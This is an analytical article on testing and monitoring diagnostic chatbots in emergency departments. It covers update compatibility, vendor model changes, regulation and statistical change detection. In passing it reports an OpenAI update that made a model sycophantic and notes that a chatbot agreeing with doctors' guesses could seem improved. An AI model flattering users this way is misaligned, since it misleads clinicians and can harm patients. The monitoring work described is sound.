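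The hospital has given a much more enthusiastic account of Shaked. In July 2026, after six months of use, the system's developers said it had cut the time to admission by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes, according to Technion UK's *AI system at Rambam spots critical ER cases within seconds* (2026). Shahar Shelly, the neurologist who led the work, also described a young woman whose face had rapidly become paralysed on one side. Staff were preparing for a stroke when the system pointed to a dental procedure two weeks earlier, and a specialist found acute gum inflammation.

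A case like this shows that an alert can be valuable, but judging the system also requires knowing how many alerts were wrong and how many patients it missed. The claims don't necessarily contradict the pilot, because doctors may have returned to the system later, and alerts reach them even when they don't seek advice.

The shorter waits are harder to credit to Shaked. Waiting times vary with the season, staffing and the number of free beds, so comparing waits before and after Shaked's introduction can't isolate its effect. The hospital has registered a larger study with a target of 20,000 patients and length of stay as its main outcome. According to the registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the study is observational and compares care with and without the system's recommendations. If doctors consult the system mostly when the ED is quiet, their patients would have left sooner anyway.

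A randomized trial would solve this, but randomizing individual patients would not work well. Shaked also sets priorities for CT scans, so patients in the comparison group would wait longer when others were moved ahead of them, which would exaggerate the system's benefit.

A better study would switch the system on and off for the whole ED in randomly chosen weeks and count every patient who arrived, whether or not a doctor read the advice. Researchers should also check the diagnoses without knowing whether the system was on, and follow up patients who went home, because a shorter stay could result from a missed diagnosis. Several hospitals would need to take part to show that the result doesn't depend on the system's inventor working there.

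### When the advice is wrong

Doctors catch some but not all of a model's errors. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before reading the model's analysis improved their marks for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after reading it, and lowered them in 12 (8% of the total). In 11 of those 12, they lost one point out of four. The changes improved marks on average, but the scoring doesn't show whether any of the 12 that lowered them would have harmed a patient. Nearly all the doctors in both groups said the model's recommendations had made them more confident, so their confidence doesn't reliably show whether the advice helped.

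Records from live care are less reassuring. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 primary care clinics in Kenya from July to September 2024, where the model gave advice inside the electronic record. Physicians who later reviewed 1,469 visits found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. In 67 of those 115 visits (58%), the harmful recommendation appeared in the clinician's final notes. Some of those clinicians may have planned the same thing without the model, so the rate of over-reliance could be lower than 58%.

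The same reviewers found 118 visits in which the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient that the final version fully dealt with. By simple count, the tool did more good than harm. But the clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. They did not always ignore the tool, since many of its harmful recommendations ended up in the notes. Primary care also gives clinicians more chances than an ED does to correct a mistake at the next visit.

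*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a model's suggestions, while specialists did not improve. The benefit was much smaller when the model's output was biased. EDs often rely at night on residents, who probably have the most to gain from good advice but are also the least experienced at spotting errors in it.

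Doctors can ask the model to explain its answer as a safeguard, but an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) studied people working with AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not reliably improve their joint performance, according to the summary in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026).

Shelly worries that doctors could lose the ability to think without help. He proposes that the system leave one step of each decision for the doctor to complete, according to Shahaf (2026) in *בני אדם טועים יותר* ("Humans Err More"). This might keep doctors in practice, but it would do less to protect a patient if the error were in a step the system had already completed.

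### An update can upset what doctors have learned

Doctors who use a model for months learn where they can trust it, but an update can make that knowledge wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will return to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and she has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. Its developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she continues to rely on it for them.

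The researchers tested the idea with a game. Online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80% of the time. Marvin's errors followed a pattern that players could discover as they played, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Players could instead have the computer work out the right answer every time, but they earned nothing for doing so.

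Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players the update introduced no new errors, and their scores improved. For others it introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right, and they did worse than players whose Marvin was never updated, because they had to relearn the pattern.

The payments show how this can happen. In the worst case, a player has learned exactly where Marvin fails, and the updated Marvin makes all its errors on objects where the player has learned to trust it.

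| | Average earnings per object |
|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents |
| After an update with no new errors, old habits | 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents |
| After the worst-case update, old habits | 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents |
| After either update, once the player has relearned | 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 cents |

The player with old habits still rejects Marvin's advice on a fifth of the objects, even though that advice is now always right, and accepts it on the rest, where Marvin now makes all its errors. Similarly, an ED doctor might have learned to rely on a chatbot for chest pain but not for dizziness. If an update improves the chatbot's answers on dizziness but makes it miss some pulmonary embolisms, the doctor will ignore most of the improved answers and accept most of the new errors.

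Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. On the 70 journal cases in the previous comparison of GPT-4 and o1-preview, the score works out at 0.94 (48 of 51). It was only 0.40 when the researchers retrained a simple program that predicted deaths in hospital, using 25 times as many examples, even though the program's predictions improved overall. They could raise compatibility by penalising new errors during training, at first with little loss of accuracy. A hospital that buys access to a finished model would have to rely on the vendor to do this.

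The game probably overstates some of the risks to emergency patients and understates others. Its players had no expertise of their own, whereas a doctor may spot a bad answer without knowing the model's record. Players also found it easier to learn error patterns that were simple and consistent. A chatbot's errors are neither, so doctors may never learn them well enough to be misled much when an update changes them. However, the players found out after every round whether Marvin had been right. An emergency doctor often never hears what happened to a patient who went home, and so could spend months trusting the chatbot on cases it tends to get wrong.

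## The argument for monitoring, and the objections to it

The case for monitoring a diagnostic chatbot for as long as doctors use it has five premises.

1. A hospital's assurance rests on tests of one version. The Boston experiment, for example, tested o1, which OpenAI had replaced long before the results appeared.
2. The version in service can change. Vendors retire snapshots, point aliases at new ones and edit hidden instructions, and their servers sometimes develop faults.
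3. A change can worsen some diagnoses even if the average improves. On 70 journal cases, o1-preview gained 14 that GPT-4 had got wrong and lost three that it had got right.
4. Doctors will not reliably notice. Each of them sees few patients with any one dangerous condition, and often never hears what happened to the ones who went home.
5. Measurement can detect the change at a bearable cost. Software can put the same cases to the model repeatedly, so most of the expense lies in choosing the cases and checking the answers.

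The argument for monitoring shows that harm is possible, but nobody knows how common it is. Monitoring is therefore a precaution, and a hospital should pay for it only if the price is reasonable.

### Newer releases are better on average

Vendors replace models because the new ones do better on most tests. A hospital that had refused every update since 2023 would now be getting much worse diagnoses than hospitals that had accepted them. A hospital that knows only that a model is newer will probably get better diagnoses by switching to it.

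How good a bet depends on which cases the update loses. If it gains *g* cases and loses *l*, it does more harm than good only when

average cost of a lost case / average cost of a gained case > *g* / *l*

For GPT-4 and o1-preview, *g*/*l* is 14/3, or about 4.7. If the lost cases are no more serious than the gained ones, the update is clearly worth having. But if the gained cases are mostly reflux and the lost ones include an aortic dissection, the lost cases could easily be more than 4.7 times as serious on average.

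There is no particular reason to expect an update to make a chatbot miss dangerous conditions it previously caught, so a hospital that compares the old and new versions will usually find that it should accept the new one. It may also find a problem it can fix, such as a prompt that no longer suits the model.

The objection also applies only to new releases. Server faults and new hidden instructions can change the same model's answers, and there is no general reason to expect these changes to improve a diagnosis.

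### Staying on one snapshot

Calling a dated snapshot of the model is probably the most useful single precaution a hospital can take, because it prevents many unannounced changes. The snapshot works only until the vendor retires it, often about a year after launch but sometimes within weeks.

A hospital on a one-year schedule therefore has to choose a new model about once a year. To compare the candidates, it needs cases with known diagnoses and a reliable way to grade the answers, both of which it would also need for monitoring. Once it has them, running the test more often adds little work and would help catch server faults, which a snapshot does not prevent.

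A hospital could go further and run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no vendor can change or retire it. The model's medical knowledge would then slowly go out of date.

*Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* reports a test of this ageing that used 363 multiple-choice questions about differences between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of an American guideline on treating COVID-19. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, whose training data probably ended before the newer version appeared, did significantly worse than models with later training data. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 all scored above 90%.

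The researchers attribute the gap to newer training data rather than larger models. Newer data must explain some of it, since a model's training data can't include advice written after its training ended. But the later models are also better in general, and the questions covered only advice that had changed. Including questions about unchanged advice would have shown how much of the gap came from general ability.

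*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is weaker evidence of ageing than its title suggests, because the researchers wrote the "outdated" advice themselves. They took 195 recommendations from current HIV and diabetes guidelines, wrote a contradictory version of each, and tested seven models on 4,290 invented scenarios. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the contradictory versions.

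A model that agreed with everything would endorse all of the current advice and reject none of the outdated advice, so GPT-4o's high score on current advice may partly reflect a tendency to agree. And because the researchers invented the outdated versions, the test measures how well a model spots altered advice, not how quickly its knowledge goes out of date.

The hospital could keep its fixed model and add new guidelines to the prompt. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested how well this works. They collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines and gave 14 models the old recommendation with evidence from the new guideline. GPT-5 graded whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and incorporated the change in full. The table shows four of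 the models.

| | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

The models' answers often mentioned that the advice had changed but left out a condition, such as which patients the new advice applies to. Some omissions were harmless, but two clinicians who checked 300 answers found 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. The open-weight models, which a hospital could run itself, all included fewer of the changes in full than the three commercial models did.

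When Zeng and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence, the share of answers that kept outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that fully incorporated the change did not rise significantly.

Ageing probably matters less for diagnosis than for treatment. Only 177 of the 1,709 changes (10%) were to diagnosis, and the symptoms of a heart attack don't change from year to year. Outbreaks are an important exception. In July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was investigating an outbreak of *Cyclospora*, an intestinal parasite, in five states (FDA, 2026). A model whose training ended that spring would have no basis for ranking the parasite higher as a possible cause when a patient has had diarrhoea for two weeks, and routine stool tests often don't include it.

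Somebody at the hospital would have to add the outbreak to the prompt, and that could change other patients' diagnoses. A patient with diarrhoea from a bowel disease might then get *Cyclospora* as the leading diagnosis. Even a hospital with a fixed model should therefore retest it whenever somebody edits the prompt.

### Whether doctors would notice

Users sometimes notice a change before the vendor does, as they did with Anthropic's server faults in 2025. But a programmer can find out within minutes that code is broken, whereas a wrong list of diagnoses shows no obvious sign of error.

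Users can also like a change that makes the model worse, as OpenAI's trial users did with its sycophantic update. A doctor may well think a chatbot has improved when it has started to agree with every diagnosis the doctor suspects.

Suppose that 1,000 patients a year come to an ED with a dangerous condition, and that the chatbot leaves the condition off its list for 5% of them. If an update raises that rate to 8%, the chatbot will miss 30 more cases a year, an average of 0.75 for each of the department's 40 doctors. The table assumes that each doctor sees 25 of these patients a year and learns of every miss.

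| | Miss rate 5% | Miss rate 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in the whole department | 50 | 80 |
| Average per doctor | 1.25 | 2 |
| Doctors who see no miss or one | 64% | 39% |
| Doctors who see two or more | 36% | 61% |

A doctor who sees two misses in a year can't conclude much, because more than a third of doctors would see at least two with the old version. After the update, 39% of doctors would still see no more than one. In practice the increase would be even harder to notice, because doctors don't learn of every miss. If they learned of half, the average number they knew about would rise from 0.6 to 1 a year.

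The increase is much easier to see across the whole department. If the model hadn't changed, the yearly total would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about seven, so a rise from 50 to 80 is more than four standard deviations. But none of the doctors would see this unless someone added up their cases. Even then, it would take months to count enough cases to be convincing, while a test on cases with known diagnoses could detect a change in a day.

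Not all the patients whose condition the chatbot missed would come to harm. Many doctors would think of the condition themselves and notice that the chatbot had not, and their reports are worth collecting. But the patients in most danger are those whose condition the doctor also misses, and that doctor would have nothing to report.

### Leaving it to the vendor

The vendor knows about a planned change first and can run far more tests than a hospital could. Many healthcare organisations think it should do the testing. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups have asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of medical devices that use generative AI, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

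Hospitals also differ greatly in what they can afford. A small rural hospital with one computer specialist can't run the same testing programme as a large teaching hospital. The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices after they enter use, and to address the lack of infrastructure and resources (24x7, *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

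These are good reasons for vendors to do more, but a vendor can't test everything that affects the diagnosis, because it doesn't have the hospital's prompt, abbreviations or patients. A coding benchmark wouldn't show if a new version dropped pneumonia from its list of possible diagnoses whenever a note from this ED included "no fever". OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update also missed a fault that affected users everywhere.

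The FDA takes a similar view of devices built on another company's model. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it says the device's manufacturer must evaluate the finished product rather than the underlying model, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. When a hospital writes its own instructions and sends its notes to a model through an API, only the hospital has the finished product.

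Vendors could still make the hospital's work much easier by announcing changes. In its paper, the FDA suggests a voluntary, confidential file where a vendor would give the agency information about its model, including any commitment to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file, with the vendor's permission, when they apply to sell a product. The FDA acknowledges in the paper that vendors have "limited incentive to disclose", according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A hospital with a large contract may have more success asking the vendor directly for notice.

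### Leaving it to the regulator in the United States

Regulators could require monitoring and spare each hospital the decision. The FDA regulates software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, but since 2016 US law has exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document from January, explains which software qualifies. It has to meet four criteria:

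- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the tracing of an electrocardiogram.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives a clinician recommendations without replacing or directing the clinician's judgement.
- It lets the clinician review the basis for each recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely mainly on the software.

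The FDA's guidance is fairly lenient toward software that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. Even when the software gives a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if the software meets the other criteria.

Software for emergency care is harder to exempt. The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis of the advice. Its example is software that uses electrocardiogram reports and blood tests to identify patients who may be having a heart attack, which it classes as a medical device. A program that lists diagnoses for everyone with chest pain seems close to this example, although a maker could argue that a doctor has time to read a list of five conditions.

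The fourth criterion would be difficult for a general-purpose model to meet in any setting. The FDA recommends that the maker describe the data behind the software and the clinical studies that validated it, so that clinicians can judge whether it suits their patients. A hospital that builds a tool on a commercial model can describe its own tests, but it usually can't say what data the vendor used to train the model.

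None of this is likely to cover a general-purpose chatbot that its vendor doesn't offer for diagnosis, even if emergency doctors routinely use it for urgent cases. The guidance is addressed to software makers and does not require hospitals to test the chatbot or monitor it for changes.

The FDA has a procedure for software that changes. Under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan along with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effect they could have. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one.

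These plans suit a company that retrains its own software, but they work poorly for a device built on someone else's model, because the device's maker can't describe a change that OpenAI or Google has not yet decided to make. They also cover only devices that the FDA reviews, which excludes chatbots outside the device rules.

The August 2026 discussion paper asks how a device maker could detect and respond to updates to the model by its supplier, for example through contracts or technical controls. It also suggests three ways to monitor a device in use: repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watching for declining performance. In return for such monitoring, the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale.

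In 2024 Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, proposed a simpler check. It asked the agency whether a nightly test would be enough to catch a cloud vendor that changed its model without notice. The firm sells this kind of work and strongly favours lighter testing before sale, so it has an interest in promoting monitoring. The nightly test is still a sensible idea for a hospital.

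None of these suggestions is a requirement yet. The FDA says its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is for discussion only and does not propose changes to policy. Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away, noting that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but took several more years to issue the main guidance.

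Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, thinks the FDA might also need new legal powers to require this kind of monitoring. Current quality rules require manufacturers to verify a released device again when they change its design, but a generative model's performance can drift without a distinct design change.

The FDA has cleared at least one device that uses a language model. UpDoc, cleared in December 2025, does a narrow task under a clinician's supervision. According to Innolitics, the model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines what happens. A change in the model could therefore affect the wording more than the medical decision. If a chatbot produces the diagnosis itself, no fixed protocol prevents a change in the model from altering the diagnosis.

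### Leaving it to the regulator in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for hospitals that use high-risk AI systems, but these duties do not apply yet. Hospitals will have to follow each system's instructions for use, assign competent staff to oversee it, monitor its operation, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists by name, which include triage of emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Diagnostic software would normally belong to the later group.

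Under the Act, a general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because a doctor could ask it for a diagnosis. But an organisation that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the supplier's duties, including managing risks, documenting the system and monitoring it after release. A hospital that officially introduced a chatbot for ED diagnosis could therefore have more duties than if it had bought a finished medical product. It is much less clear how this would apply to doctors who use a chatbot in a browser on their own initiative.

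A European hospital that waits for these duties to take effect could leave its diagnostic chatbot unmonitored until August 2028, and American hospitals have no such date. Hospitals in both places can already choose to monitor, and the reasons for doing so apply whichever organisation the law eventually makes responsible.

### Tracking abilities or tasks

People who agree that hospitals should monitor their models still disagree about what to measure. Older prediction software does one task, such as estimating a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Developers train it on records from particular hospitals, and it becomes less accurate as patients and medical practice change. Hospitals therefore monitor each program separately and expect its accuracy to fall.

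Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that this expectation does not apply to general-purpose models. Nobody trained such a model to predict sepsis in one population, so a change in the population doesn't necessarily make it worse. They expect its performance to vary for other reasons, such as new prompts, outdated knowledge and changes in how people use it. They also warn that a hospital may not know when the vendor has updated the model.

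This criticism does not affect the five premises, which concern changes to the model and do not assume that an unchanged model gets worse over time. A change in the patients can still affect accuracy. In EarlyDx, every system did worse as patients' age increased, so a chatbot's average accuracy would fall if a retirement community opened near the hospital, even with the same model and prompt.

Kellogg and colleagues propose monitoring abilities that many tasks share, such as summarising, extracting information, translating and answering clinical questions, instead of checking each task separately. They give the example of a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from conversations and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in all three, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern in any one. When the hospital combines the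 reports, it finds that the omissions happen when the input is too long. A program that shortens the input then fixes the problem in all three tasks.

To see why combining helps, suppose each task produces 1,000 documents a month and an update raises the share with a serious omission from 1% to 1.5%.

| | Expected before | Expected after | Rise, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task | 10 | 15 | 1.6 |
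| Three tasks combined | 30 | 45 | 2.8 |

A rise of 1.6 standard deviations happens by chance fairly often, while one of 2.8 is rare. Combining tasks also saves work, because a hospital with 50 uses for a model can't run 50 monitoring programmes, and doctors will keep finding new uses. All the tasks use the same model, so a problem in one is a good reason to check the others.

The gain depends on the update affecting the tasks in a similar way. If it harms one and improves another, the combined figure may not change. Answering clinical questions is a very broad ability, so a model could get better at explaining test results and worse at recognising strokes in dizzy patients. The combined figure might not show the decline, because the stroke cases would be a tiny part of the total.

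Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need human oversight and checks of the specific task. They argue this only briefly, but two of their observations support it. A model's behaviour can vary unpredictably between groups of patients, and many aspects of its performance have no automatic measure known to match human judgement. Indirect evidence from other tasks isn't enough when a missed diagnosis can kill someone within hours.

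Kellogg and colleagues propose a framework but don't report a trial of it in a hospital. They also acknowledge that staff may write their own prompts for private use and never tell the hospital, which is a problem for any kind of monitoring. Many emergency doctors use chatbots this way. Kellogg and colleagues suggest rewarding people who report such uses and giving them resources to develop these uses properly, which seems more likely to work than a ban.

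A hospital could combine the two approaches fairly easily for ED diagnosis. It could treat problems with the model's summaries or translations as an early sign that something has changed. It would still need to test the model on emergency patients and report results separately for chest pain, dizziness and other complaints that can conceal a dangerous condition.

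## Detecting a changed model with a fixed set of cases

A fixed test set is an unchanging set of cases that a hospital runs repeatedly to check whether a model's answers have changed. Hospital laboratories already check their analysers this way, using control samples with known contents. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) proposes the same routine for chatbots. In 190 questions, Harada asked ChatGPT 5.4 which of two things was harder, using materials such as marshmallow and steel and words such as "kindness" and "death". The model gave consistent answers to all 64 repeated pairs. This consistency would make a later change easy to spot, but the questions don't test diagnosis, so an ED needs a set of its own cases.

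A fixed set of cases can help show whether the model has changed and whether it has got worse at diagnosis. Detecting a change takes much less work because it requires no reference diagnoses or grading. For older prediction software, *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends separate statistical tests for a change in the patients and for a fall in accuracy.

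### Choosing the cases

The hospital starts with a random sample of its own ED visits. The sample includes patients who went home, whom the Boston experiment and EarlyDx left out. The visits should be at least a few months old, so that later tests and return visits have had time to reveal what was wrong. Two doctors read each complete record and agree on a reference diagnosis.

Somebody then cuts off each record at the point where doctors would use the chatbot. If that is after the first examination, the case of the man with chest pain would include his history and normal electrocardiogram, but not his CT scan.

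A random sample contains few dangerous conditions, so the hospital adds cannot-miss cases from earlier years. It also adds atypical presentations, such as pneumonia without fever or a stroke that causes only dizziness. It should report the results on these added cases separately, because a set with many rare cases doesn't show how accurate the model is on ordinary patients.

Only cases that the current model gets right can show a later loss of accuracy. But if staff select these cases from a single run, some of the correct answers will have been lucky, and the model will score lower on the next run even if nothing has changed.

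Some cases should appear twice, once as written and once with a doctor's mistaken guess added, such as "probably reflux". If an update makes the model more inclined to agree with users, its accuracy should drop mainly in the cases that include the guess.

The hospital should not publish the cases, and its contract should forbid the vendor from training on them, because every test sends the cases to the vendor's servers.

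### Running the cases and keeping the answers

Changing the prompt can also change the chatbot's answers. In Harada's experiment, changes to the prompt's style or language left every answer the same, but a broader rewrite reversed three of 36. The hospital should therefore run the test with exactly the prompt that its doctors' software sends, and start a new baseline whenever somebody edits that prompt.

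To set a baseline, the hospital runs each case several times on the version in use. Five runs of 600 cases would give 3,000 answers. The hospital stores the full text of each answer with the date, model name, prompt and settings. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends keeping such records because the original model may later be unavailable. The records also let the hospital grade old and new answers in the same way.

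A single run is a poor baseline. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and presents this as a sign of an unannounced change in the vendor's systems. The failure could equally have come from run-to-run variation, which repeated runs on the first day would have helped to measure.

A reasonable schedule would be a small check every day and the full set every month. The hospital should also run the full set before any planned switch, while the old version is still available. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that later models did better on average but varied widely within each release period, and it recommends re-evaluation before upgrades. Sheng and Lu found no signal that reliably predicted which cases would be lost, so the hospital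 has to run the cases to find out.

The daily requests should go out at different hours and through the same account as the doctors' requests. With a fault like Anthropic's "sticky" misrouting, a test that always ran at 3 a.m. could reach unaffected servers while the doctors' notes went to faulty ones.

### Whether the model has changed

Suppose a chatbot is given the same note ten times in March and lists reflux first seven times, then is given it ten times in June and lists reflux first twice. An unchanged model would still produce a gap at least that large about 7% of the time. One note is therefore weak evidence of a change, but a statistical test can combine results from many notes.

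Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that uses the whole text of the answers. It works in four steps:

1. Collect about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the model at one time, and the same number later.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, count the positions at which the two texts have the same token or character.
3. Check whether answers from the same date resemble each other more than answers from different dates do.
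4. Shuffle the dates at random many times and repeat the comparison. If a gap as large as the real one rarely appears in the shuffled data, the model has probably changed.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical change about three times in four. The changes included storing the model's numbers less precisely, which vendors do to save money. For less than a dollar per audit, Gao and colleagues then compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the versions Meta had published, and found that 11 differed.

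A changed model isn't necessarily less accurate. On a programming task, the size of the difference in text was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39). The test can also miss changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that the test's power to detect when smaller models were stored at lower precision was usually close to 5%, no better than chance, and that different serving software could produce false results. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) instead compares a service's answers with those of a local copy of the model, but hospitals can't use this method on ChatGPT or Claude because they have no local copy.

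Later methods cost far less. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for over four months. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to its first output token and looked for lasting shifts. At GPT-4.1 prices, this would cost 14 cents a year per service. They found 37 suspected changes, including two in the four services run by Microsoft's Azure and none in the 19 run by OpenAI. A hospital that uses GPT models through Microsoft's cloud should therefore test that service directly.

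Only 23% of the services that the researchers could reach on one large marketplace returned these probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) needs only the text. It searches for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, so that the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at a temperature of 0. A tiny change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two stops appearing. The method cost about a thirtieth as much as the next best one that uses only text. Over 23 days, it flagged lasting changes in eight of 53 services. In one of those cases, the provider confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

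This method works best at very low temperatures, which some of the newest commercial models no longer accept. For those models, a hospital may have to use the test by Gao and colleagues, which they ran at a temperature of 1.

Even a dated snapshot is worth checking for changes. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a grader built on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 showed a strong effect in all eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight identical runs in June. It concludes that an unannounced update to the model is the only plausible explanation. The difference is far too large to be chance, but a fault in the researchers' software could also produce a result of exactly zero in every run. Stored answers to a few ordinary prompts would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

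A cheap daily check is best used as a trigger for running the full test set. A harmless change of hardware can alter its result, and it can miss a harmful change, such as a new vendor safety filter that blocks notes about overdoses but doesn't affect the model's answer to the prompt "x".

### Whether the model has got worse

To find out whether diagnosis has got worse, the hospital grades the old and new models' answers to each case. It counts the cases that only the old model got right (losses) and those that only the new model got right (gains). It then uses McNemar's test, which Brodeur and colleagues used on GPT-4 and o1-preview, to check whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain.

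When fewer than 25 cases have changed, researchers often use an exact version of the test, as *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) does. It treats each changed case as a fair coin toss. Suppose accuracy on 200 cases falls from 80% to 76% because 12 answers changed from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. In 16 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 occurs 7.7% of the time, so the fall is not significant at the usual 5% level. A split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 occurs 2.1% of the time, so that fall would be significant.

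The hospital should decide how many cases it needs before it begins. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the approximate number is

*n* = 7.85 × (*l* + *g*) / (*l* − *g*)²

where *l* and *g* are the shares of all cases that it expects to lose and gain. The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. This is a slightly rounded-up form of a formula in Kotawala (2026), *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. If an update loses 10% of cases and gains 5%, the calculation is 7.85 × 0.15 / 0.0025, or about 470 cases.

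| Lost | Gained | Fall in accuracy | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 10 points | 160 |
| 6% | 1% | 5 points | 220 |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 470 |
| 15% | 10% | 5 points | 780 |
| 8% | 5% | 3 points | 1,130 |

Detecting the same five-point fall takes more than three times as many cases when many diagnoses change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Some of those changes are only run-to-run variation. Averaging several runs of each case reduces this variation and therefore the number of cases needed. Each case then has an average score instead of a right or wrong result, so the hospital would use a paired t-test or a bootstrap, which estimates chance variation by resampling the cases. With either method, repeated runs of a case still count as one case.

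Testing both versions on the same cases reduces the number of cases needed. If the hospital tested the old version on one set of patients and the new one on another, it would need about 1,090 cases in each set to detect a fall in accuracy from 80% to 75%. Kotawala compared the two approaches on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that testing on separate sets typically required 2.15 times as many cases as testing on the same set.

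A non-significant result doesn't show that the new version is as good as the old one. If the new version misses 12 of 200 cases that the old one got right, and gets right 10 that the old one missed, the estimated fall in accuracy is one percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 5.6 points to a gain of 3.6. Dolin and colleagues suggest setting the largest acceptable fall in advance. A hospital that set this limit at three points could not be confident from these results that the new version met it, and would need to test more cases.

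### Dangerous conditions

Rare, dangerous misses need many more cases than hospitals might expect. Suppose the new version lists the correct diagnosis in all 60 cannot-miss cases. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no misses would be

0.95<sup>60</sup> = 0.046

or nearly one in 20. A perfect score on 60 cases is therefore still compatible with a miss rate of almost 5%. As a rule of thumb, when a test finds no misses in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. To rule out a rate above 1%, the hospital would need 300 cases without a miss.

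Detecting a rise in the miss rate is also hard. If the new version newly misses 4% of the dangerous cases and newly catches 1%, raising the miss rate from 5% to 8%, the formula gives about 440 cases. A large ED could collect that many in a year or two, but a small one would have to pool cases with other hospitals, which makes them harder to keep private.

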